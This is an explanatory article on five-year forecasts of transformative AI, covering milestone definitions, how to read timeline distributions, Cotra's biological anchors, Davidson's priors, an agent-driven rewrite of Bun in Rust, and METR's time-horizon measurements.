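# Five-year forecasts of transformative AI: how they are made and whether they are realistic

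## What a five-year forecast of transformative AI predicts

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree widely about when it might arrive. Some expect decisive milestones as early as 2027 and others around the middle of the century, and many moved their dates earlier during 2026. Each forecast is a *timeline*, which in this field means a probability distribution over the date when a defined milestone arrives. To judge a timeline, readers need to know what the milestone is and what sort of date the forecaster has given, but headlines such as "AGI by 2030" usually omit both.

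### The events that forecasters have in mind

The definition above comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016) set it out in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, when the organisation was about to make the risks of AI a priority. He called it rough and added a more detailed version, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition on that historic scale. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

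Karnofsky admitted that neither version strictly implies the other, and the choice between them affects when transformative AI would count as having arrived. The rough definition depends on an effect that may become clear only years later. Under the clause about jobs, a system would count from the day it could do the work, even if employers took another ten years to hand the work over. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions then in use and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous.

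Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. Karnofsky intended transformative AI to be the broader term, one that would include a system that enormously accelerated science but was poor at everything else. AGI is a difficult term to use because nearly everyone sets a different threshold for it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), a post from a consultancy, uses a four-stage scale on which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra already qualifies as AGI at the lowest stage.

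Many forecasts with a horizon of a few years start from AI agents: language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a human directing each step. Agents became dependable enough for serious work only recently. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, dates the change to late 2025, when programmers found that they could leave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to carry out significant projects alone. Soon they were posting whole games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from a single short prompt. Agents that can write software can also write the software with which AI companies develop better AI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, therefore dates a series of milestones along that road, in this expected order:

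- An Automated Coder (AC), in the definition of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), exists once a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, exists roughly when a company would sooner fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have a team of the best human researchers in the world with no AI.
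- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could therefore automate white-collar work in general.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also forecasts a date for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The milestones come in this order because writing software is one part of AI research, which is itself one part of cognitive work. The order does not determine how long each step takes. As Wiblin points out, coding takes up a shrinking share of AI company staff's time as AI takes it over, and the messier work that remains could lag behind by many years. Researchers also need what forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments deserve scarce computing power and drawing the right lessons from them. An AC could lack it almost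 entirely. A SAR might be useless at designing machinery, but TED-AI could not be, because its definition covers visual and spatial work such as that of mechanical engineers, as a reply to a reader's question under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* confirmed. Forecasters who place the three milestones close together do so because they expect automated researchers to speed up everything that comes after them, which is a separate assumption from their date for an AC.

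Where transformative AI falls in this sequence depends on how it is defined. Under Karnofsky's clause about science, it could arrive before TED-AI, through systems that excel in a few fields. If it is defined by its effect on the economy, it could arrive well after TED-AI, once firms have put the systems to use.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project update, one reader objected that the AC test rests on a choice no company faces. Either option would badly hurt a company and leave it behind its rivals, the reader argued, so even two forecasters in the same group could not settle a dispute by looking at what happened. Another reader proposed watching for the point at which spending on AI approaches the payroll for engineers, which an outsider could at least measure. A third complained that "virtually all" tasks means little until somebody specifies "virtually", since the last few per cent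 may be by far the hardest. The project conceded the weaknesses of the AC test but said that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. That is a fair defence of AC as a forecasting target, but it means that AC may be reached without any agreement on the date.

### How the wording moves the date

Small changes in a milestone's wording can measurably change the forecast, even when the same person makes both forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published his timelines in the organisation's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE stands for software engineering). One of his milestones is AI R&D parity, the point at which a leading AI company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research and development than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave this a 30% chance by the end of 2028. For full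 automation, where firing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%, he gave perhaps 26% by the same date.

Much larger gaps open up between groups. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. In the survey behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI had to be a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The yardstick is human performance in 2025, and the system must win on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The event that panellists dated was a step further on again: the year in which more than half of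 the panel would agree that such a system exists. (A footnote to the same report describes the bar differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

Suppose an AI company builds a system that outdoes the best human AI researchers, keeps it for internal use, and finds that it is mediocre at tax law. AI Futures would count it as a SAR. Under the panel's definition, AGI would not yet exist, because the system is not for sale and fails in at least one occupation. These different definitions explain part of the gap between AI Futures' expectation of a SAR in 2027 and the panel's median of 2050 for AGI. But the two groups also disagree about the technology, since AI Futures gives a substantial chance that TED-AI, which requires at least as much skill as the panel's AGI, will arrive before 2028.

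*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the date for a 50% chance was 2047 when the question concerned all tasks and 2116 when it concerned the full automation of all occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so a view about the technology can't easily justify the 69-year gap. The respondents were probably reacting to the phrasing, which is a reason to treat any single survey date with suspicion.

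Charts that put many forecasters on one axis hide these differences. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) applies a single definition, under which AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, but acknowledges that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters it shows. Forecasters who share a definition can still disagree about what it requires. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project define an AC in the same words but differ over how long and how reliably AI must be able to work to qualify. Lifland estimates that this difference alone moves the model's date from October 2028 to December 2029.

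### Median, mode and percentile

The median of a timeline is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving. Other percentiles work the same way, so if the 25th percentile is 2028, the forecaster gives it a 25% chance of arriving by then. The mode is the most likely year. For AI milestones the mode is usually earlier than the median, because a milestone cannot arrive before today but might take decades, and the possibility of very late dates makes the median later without changing the mode.

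A scenario can have a year in its title even if its writers don't think transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive by then, and readers of *AI 2027* can easily miss this. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team tried to depict what it thought most likely, though one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. The team then had to fill in details that it knew to be individually improbable. He recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs acquire in the story.

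The gap between the median dates of two milestones can also differ from the median time between them. Suppose that milestone A takes one year with a probability of 60% and ten years with a probability of 40%, and that milestone B follows A after an independent delay with the same odds. The median for A and the median delay are both one year. Yet B arrives within two years only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and its median is eleven years. Subtracting A's median from B's therefore gives ten years, although the median delay is one. In Redwood Research's post, for example, Greenblatt's medians for AI R&D parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a median wait of only about 1.75 years between them if parity comes before 2035. Part of the difference arises because progress after parity tends to be faster in scenarios where parity comes early.

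### What a forecast takes for granted

Many published timelines are conditional, meaning they give the probability of an event assuming that something else is true. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, which is roughly 20% without the assumption (0.8 × 0.25). This figure is approximate because the product of two medians may differ from the median of the experts' individual products.

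Near-term forecasts more often assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues make their dates conditional on this. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a companion to *AI 2027*, also assumes no large catastrophes or significant supply chain disruptions. Greenblatt accounts for ordinary regulation but mostly leaves out aggressive policy responses, and says that leaving them out may be a mistake.

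Turning a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an overall probability requires weighting the chances with and without a slowdown by how likely each case is. In a hypothetical example, if a milestone has a 60% chance by some date without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. A forecaster can be right about what is technically possible by that date, yet the milestone may not be reached because governments or companies intervene.

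### Reading one distribution

Greenblatt's figures from spring 2026 are a convenient example to work through. His own text gives a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and a median of early 2031. The other numbers below come from *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a machine-written summary that reproduces his table, so they are somewhat less reliable.

| Chance of arrival | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
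|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 11% | 27% | 39% |
| AI R&D parity | 7% | 19% | 30% |

His median date for parity was early 2031, almost five years after he wrote, but he saw a 30% chance of it by 2028, less than three years away. Someone who heard only the median might wrongly infer that there was no need to prepare before 2030.

The figures are cumulative, so the chance for a single year is the difference between neighbouring columns. For an AC, this is 16 percentage points in 2027 and 12 in 2028. If the later part of the curve is smooth, 2027 is the most likely single year, even though Greenblatt thought it much more likely than not that there would be no AC by the end of 2027.

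If 2027 ends without one, the chance for 2028 rises from 12% to (39 − 27) / (100 − 27), or about 16%, because the 27% assigned to earlier dates is ruled out and the remaining 73% is scaled up to 100%. For parity, the same calculation gives 11 / 81, or about 14%. Half of the remaining 81 points is 40.5, so the median for parity moves to where the original curve reaches 59.5%, some way beyond early 2031. A forecaster can therefore push a median back simply because time has passed, without changing their mind. In practice, the year would bring other news too, and a near miss in December 2027 ought to raise the chance for 2028 well above 16%.

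These numbers are only an example of how to read a distribution. Greenblatt called his views unstable and had moved towards later dates in the week before he published. The numbers also predate November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for a SAR earlier, to 2027.

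## How forecasts were made before AI agents, and why they felt abstract

When Greenblatt made his forecast in spring 2026, he could examine software that agents had already built. Forecasters in 2020 had nothing comparable. The most advanced language model of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3, continued text that a person had begun, and nobody could say how far that was from doing a scientist's job. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy tried to estimate a date anyway. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to create transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. Tom Davidson set aside most details of the technology and treated AGI as a research goal with some chance of success each year.

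### Biological anchors

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, even though she warned that it might contain errors and asked readers not to share its main graphics on social media. She estimated when a project might be able to afford the compute (the amount of calculation) needed to train a single model that would be transformative when run in many copies. Researchers measure compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ of them.

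Cotra chose compute partly because it is easy to measure and partly because it seemed to be the main limit on the field's progress, according to a summary of her report by the research institute Epoch AI. Many successful methods were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more compute to run them.

The hard part was estimating how much computation would be enough. The human brain is a working example of general intelligence, so Cotra asked how much computation had gone into producing one. The answer depends on what counts as the brain's training, so she used six different estimates, the "biological anchors" of the report's name.

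| Anchor | What training a transformative model would take | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
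| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra estimated training compute for the three horizon anchors by multiplying the compute a brain-sized network would use per second of experience by the number of seconds of experience it would need in training. That number depends on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. This might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra called the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

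For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. She gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six figures were far too low.

These requirements assumed the algorithms of 2020. To find out when a project could meet them, Cotra projected three trends:

- Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.
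- The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years.
- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

The probability for any year is then the weighted share of the requirement estimates that a project could afford to meet by that year. This gave 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

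A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same median. Together the three trends imply that effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 2.4 times a year. The medium-horizon requirement is some 11.5 powers of ten above GPT-3. At 2.4 times a year, covering that distance takes 30 years, which leads to 2050. (This leaves out the fast growth before 2025 and the later ceilings, which pull in opposite directions.)

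### How the anchors' inputs turned out

Scott Alexander revisited the model in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of forecast and measured growth. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But companies also lengthened their training runs, which her model ignored, and researchers made training about three times as efficient each year, whereas she had assumed about 1.3 times. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Alexander says she expected 3.6-fold growth, but her own rates multiply to about 2.4.

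With growth of 10.7 times a year, the 30 years in the simple calculation become 11, and the forecast moves from 2050 to 2031. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would move it to about 2035. Crox made the same correction more rigorously, using Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added a term for AI speeding up its own development. The measured rates moved Davidson's median from 2043 to 2030.

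Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed even slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can optimise directly for a fixed benchmark but not for a model that nobody has built. However, researchers had already made most of the available gains in matching AlexNet, which had become an easy target, and later research found much faster improvement on hard tasks. Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, which led the blogger nostalgebraist to complain that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

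These data correct the model's estimate of the supply of compute, but they don't show whether transformative AI requires anything close to 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The deeper criticisms concern that requirement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, did not trust the anchors. He also argued that if existing methods would produce transformative AI only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner.

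Alexander thinks that no such break with existing methods has occurred. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* disagrees, citing test-time compute, which means letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. The post argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with at most about ten times the compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. A commenter replied that test-time compute was a one-off gain of perhaps two years, because the extra calculation soon costs more than hiring people. Either way, Yudkowsky's view that the 2050s were too late has held up better than Cotra's median.

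The evolution anchor has also been criticised because nematodes account for over 90% of its computation, though it is hard to see what their nervous systems have to do with how human brains arose. The reply to Alexander treats this as evidence that the whole method had become detached from reality. Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. That may justify the median, but it doesn't justify the early part of the distribution. By 2030 a project on Cotra's trends could have afforded only the lowest requirements, so her 8% depended mostly on the weight she gave to those. This was the part of the model that mattered for the next five years, and it had the least support.

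David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, raised a further objection. Cotra had estimated that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain. Her reference points included dialysis machines compared with kidneys, solar panels compared with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contained little information about the algorithms of 2020.

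### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, started from far less information. He imagined someone in 1956, when AI research began as a field, who knew only that researchers were trying to build AGI. He asked how likely that person should think success was in the first year, and how the estimate should change with each year of failure.

Davidson treated AI research as a series of trials, like tosses of a coin whose bias nobody knows. The classic formula for such cases is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a probability of 1/(*n* + 2). For the first trial that is one half, an absurd chance of achieving AGI in 1956. Davidson therefore generalised the rule so that the forecaster can choose the probability of success on the first trial, *p*. In the simplest version:

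chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

Suppose each year is one trial and *p* is 1 in 300. In 2020, after 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance within the next 16 years is about 4%. With Laplace's one half in place of 1 in 300, the same calculation gives about 20%. A first guess 150 times larger gives an answer only about five times larger, because the answer also depends heavily on the long run of failures.

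A trial can also be defined as a researcher-year or an increase in available compute. Under either definition, the present contains many more trials than the 1960s did, so the near-term chance rises. Davidson's central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices gave results from 1% to 18%. In Epoch AI's later review of forecasts, this approach gives 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. The biological anchors model gives nearly the same probability for 2030, but one 36 percentage points higher for 2050. Epoch's staff trusted biological anchors more, with a weight of 0.50 against 0.28 for Davidson's approach.

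One commenter under *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's report, called the framework useless because AI research had no clear first trial and any probability assigned to one was meaningless. This is too harsh, since Davidson meant to supply a starting point that other evidence would then shift, and in the example above a bad first guess can do only limited damage. A more serious weakness is that the method doesn't count partial progress. With yearly trials, 2020 is one more failure, just as it would have been if nobody had built GPT-3.

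### Why such dates felt abstract

Many people who heard these forecasts never got as far as disputing the numbers. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, describes his own reaction as a journalist in 2015, when he went to a conference of the effective altruism movement expecting to hear about bed nets against malaria and found that most conversations were about the risks of AI. He could think about self-driving cars, because companies were already testing them. An AI that could outsmart people required "a great many imaginative leaps", and he dismissed it. He also assumed that if the matter were serious, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Matthews now considers this a bad mistake. (He also now works for the organisation that published Cotra's and Davidson's reports, so he isn't a neutral witness.)

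His reaction was psychological and had little bearing on the date, since an event can be hard to imagine and still be close. The silence of insurers was weak evidence at best, because they might not have looked into the question.

Other reasons to give the forecasts little weight were sounder. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) points out that AI progress had no natural metric comparable to temperature in climate research. Forecasts often relied on intuition instead. He considers the biological anchors impressive but heavily reliant on theory, since the analogy between a brain and a training run is far from obvious. No unit allowed researchers to compare what GPT-3 could do with what a transformative model would have to do. FLOP measured the computation used to train a model, but nobody knew how to convert that into useful work.

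The most important inputs were also impossible to observe, which gave forecasters a lot of freedom in choosing them. No experiment in 2020 could have measured the effective horizon length of transformative AI, or the probability that a field would achieve AGI in its first year. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted some other input to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Outsiders can't check this, but with several unmeasured inputs in a model, it could happen without any dishonesty.

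Finally, events could hardly prove the forecasts wrong within a few years. If Cotra's model gives transformative AI an 8% chance by 2030, neither outcome would be strong evidence against it, since the model predicts that AI will probably not arrive by then, and events with an 8% chance sometimes happen. By contrast, a critic offered Alexander a $5,000 bet, recorded in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy within three years. Payment would be due on 14 February 2029, and one of them would be proved wrong by that date. Still, the biological anchors could be tested, because their growth rates were measurable, and within five years Crox could show which of those rates had failed.

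Weak evidence is a reason to make a forecast's distribution wider, but not later. Alexander complains that critics often went from "this model may be wrong" to "nothing unusual will happen soon", although a model can err in either direction and this one predicted progress that was too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that Cotra's distribution was too narrow because she entered the main growth rates as single fixed values. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving by the date that Alexander considered the current median forecast in 2026.

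### Bun

Agents made AI forecasting less abstract because researchers could measure progress by the length of task an AI can complete, and because agents did work that people already knew how to value.

Bun is a toolkit for running, testing and packaging programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code runs on it. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he moved it to Rust from Zig, the language he first wrote it in. Mistakes in managing memory had caused crashes and leaks in Bun, and the Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes before a program runs. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, and could neither fix bugs nor add features during that time. He did the rewrite in 11 days with a pre-release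 version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

Sumner began by discussing with Claude, for about three hours, how to translate each pattern in the code, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Other agents traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, he started the full run, and within about two minutes the agents were interfering with each other's changes in a shared copy of the code. He banned the commands responsible and spread the work over four copies, with 16 agents on each.

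At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two more agents reviewed every line without seeing the first agent's reasoning, looking only for ways the code would fail. Still, none of the program worked at this stage. Further rounds of agents fixed the compiler errors, got individual commands to run, and then worked through Bun's test suite. The suite makes about a million checks and is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as it had the Zig one. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading output. When something went wrong, he had Claude change the process that produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand.

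Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so his account also advertises his employer's product. Simon Willison, an independent developer, provides some outside support for it. In July he inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased version of Bun in it, along with the names of 563 Rust files. He concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026).

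Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project and had fallen out with Sumner, is an even better witness. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) admits that he "didn't think the technology was there" for the attempt, and accepts that Sumner succeeded.

Kelley doubts the quality of the new code. He asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch the bugs in a million new lines that no person has reviewed, if they missed so many in the old code. Rust rules out some of the old bugs. But Sumner had asked for a close translation, which still contained "unsafe" Rust code, where the compiler's guarantees are weaker, and he planned to reduce the amount of it only after the release. The tests show that the new Bun behaves like the old one in the situations they cover, but the translation may have introduced faults elsewhere that nobody has found yet.

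### Whether a vivid case is evidence

How much anyone should learn from Bun depends on what they believed before. Kelley had expected the attempt to fail, so its success gave him a good reason to change his mind. A vivid example can also correct a real error for people who, like Matthews in 2015, gave the subject almost no weight because the technology did not exist. But forecasters who already rely on measurements of what agents can do have probably included such an ability in their estimates, so moving the date again would count it twice.

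People also generalise from vivid cases. In May the developer Mitchell Hashimoto concluded, in a comment Willison quoted, that Bun could be in "probably any language they want in roughly a week or two". This may be true for Bun, but few other projects start with half a million lines of code that define exactly what the result should do and a million automatic checks to confirm it. A scientist deciding which experiment to run next has no earlier version to copy, and may wait months to find out whether the choice was good. People also write long blog posts about successful rewrites more often than about failed ones.

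The Bun rewrite would probably have been almost as likely if transformative AI were still decades away. Agents could have managed it whether AI is about to automate research or will stall at tasks whose results a computer can check. The rewrite is therefore strong evidence that agents can carry out some large projects, but much weaker evidence about when they will do the rest of a researcher's job.

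Cotra had drawn a similar distinction in March 2026, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Agents had by then written a web browser and a compiler, and she judged that they could already do software tasks that would take a person more than a hundred hours, provided the tasks were specified as exactly as those. Fully automating AI research would also take judgement and creativity, and AI still seemed worse at both than human researchers. She gave full automation a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year, but wrote that for the first time she could not rule it out by extrapolating a solid trend.

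## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

When Cotra wrote about tasks that would take a person more than a hundred hours, she used a unit that forecasters did not have in 2020. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The AI itself may finish in minutes what takes a person a working day. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, where Cotra was working by the time she wrote.

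Before METR introduced this measure, researchers mostly tracked AI progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly everything right, so researchers write a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. No benchmark was both easy enough for OpenAI's GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and hard enough for Claude in 2025. METR's solution was to grade every task by how long it takes a person.

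### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) combines three collections of tasks. The first consists of 66 tasks written for the paper, each a single step in a programmer's work that takes between 1 and 30 seconds. HCAST supplies longer, self-contained software tasks, and RE-Bench supplies AI research problems on which most experts can make progress given eight hours.

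METR then timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. If nobody completed a task, METR estimated how long it would take. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on every task, usually with the same scaffold (the software through which a model runs commands and receives the results). A program checked whether each attempt succeeded.

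Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, and uses the logarithm of human time, so the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from one hour to two. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, then *t* / *h* is 1 and the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

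### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the whole curve. At an 80% chance of success, the odds of failure are 1/4, so (27/289)^*k* = 1/4, with both times in minutes, and *k* = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.585. Doubling a task's length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5.

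For a task of eight hours, (480/289)^0.585 is about 1.35, and the chance of success is 1/2.35, or 43%. Opus 4.5 would therefore still complete about two in five of the tasks that take a person a full working day, although they are well beyond its 50% horizon. But the same shallow curve means that the model needs much shorter tasks before it becomes dependable:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
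|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that a graph based on a 50% success threshold leaves out reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failure. A programmer who can test the result may be happy to discard half the attempts. A commenter under the forum post *METR Time Horizons* gave the contrasting example of an AI that moves a large ship, where even an attempt is expensive.

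The last rows of the table are unreliable, though, because METR's data provide little evidence about success rates of 95% or 99%, as Marcus also points out. Those rows depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers another shape, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. With the same 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, this curve gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, nearly 40 times the 7 seconds in the table. It also gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, far above METR's 27. Opus 4.5 evidently failed at quite a few short tasks for reasons that had little to do with their length.

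Even the 80% horizon is less exact than it looks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model that succeeds at about 80% of tasks in this range could therefore have an 80% horizon almost anywhere within it, and a few lucky or unlucky runs could change the estimate a lot.

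Difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, so a model can go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the progress in 2023 and 2024 was therefore easier than it appeared on METR's chart. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, so this objection doesn't apply to the growth since then.

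### What an hour of human work means here

*BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting how long tasks take people, notes that METR's human testers knew the field but had no background on the particular task. An employee who has worked on the same software for years would often be faster. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that the difference can be as much as tenfold, in which case a task that METR rates at four hours might take that employee only 24 minutes.

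Time horizons also apply only to the kind of task that METR tested. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions. When they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, although these horizons were growing at a similar rate. Work inside a company also differs from METR's tasks. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents in October completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

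The definition of a time horizon becomes unclear for very long tasks. METR (2026) asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job without feedback. METR's tasks can't distinguish between the two, because none involves interacting with a person. They are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration.

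### From four minutes to sixteen hours

METR has changed both its tasks and its calculations, so published horizons for the same model differ. It estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on its original suite of tasks. METR (2026) introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the models it left out were no longer available or had never been near the frontier. Opus 4.5's estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes on the new suite. In March METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

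The table gives 50% horizons on the newer suite. Most of the later values are rounded figures from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last is from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Released | Before the March 2026 correction | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 40 minutes |
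| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | – | At least 16 hours |

The rise is far too large for the correction to explain, but the differences between neighbouring models in 2026 are much less certain. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so chance could partly explain why it appeared to double GPT-5.2's horizon within two months. David Rein of METR wrote at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

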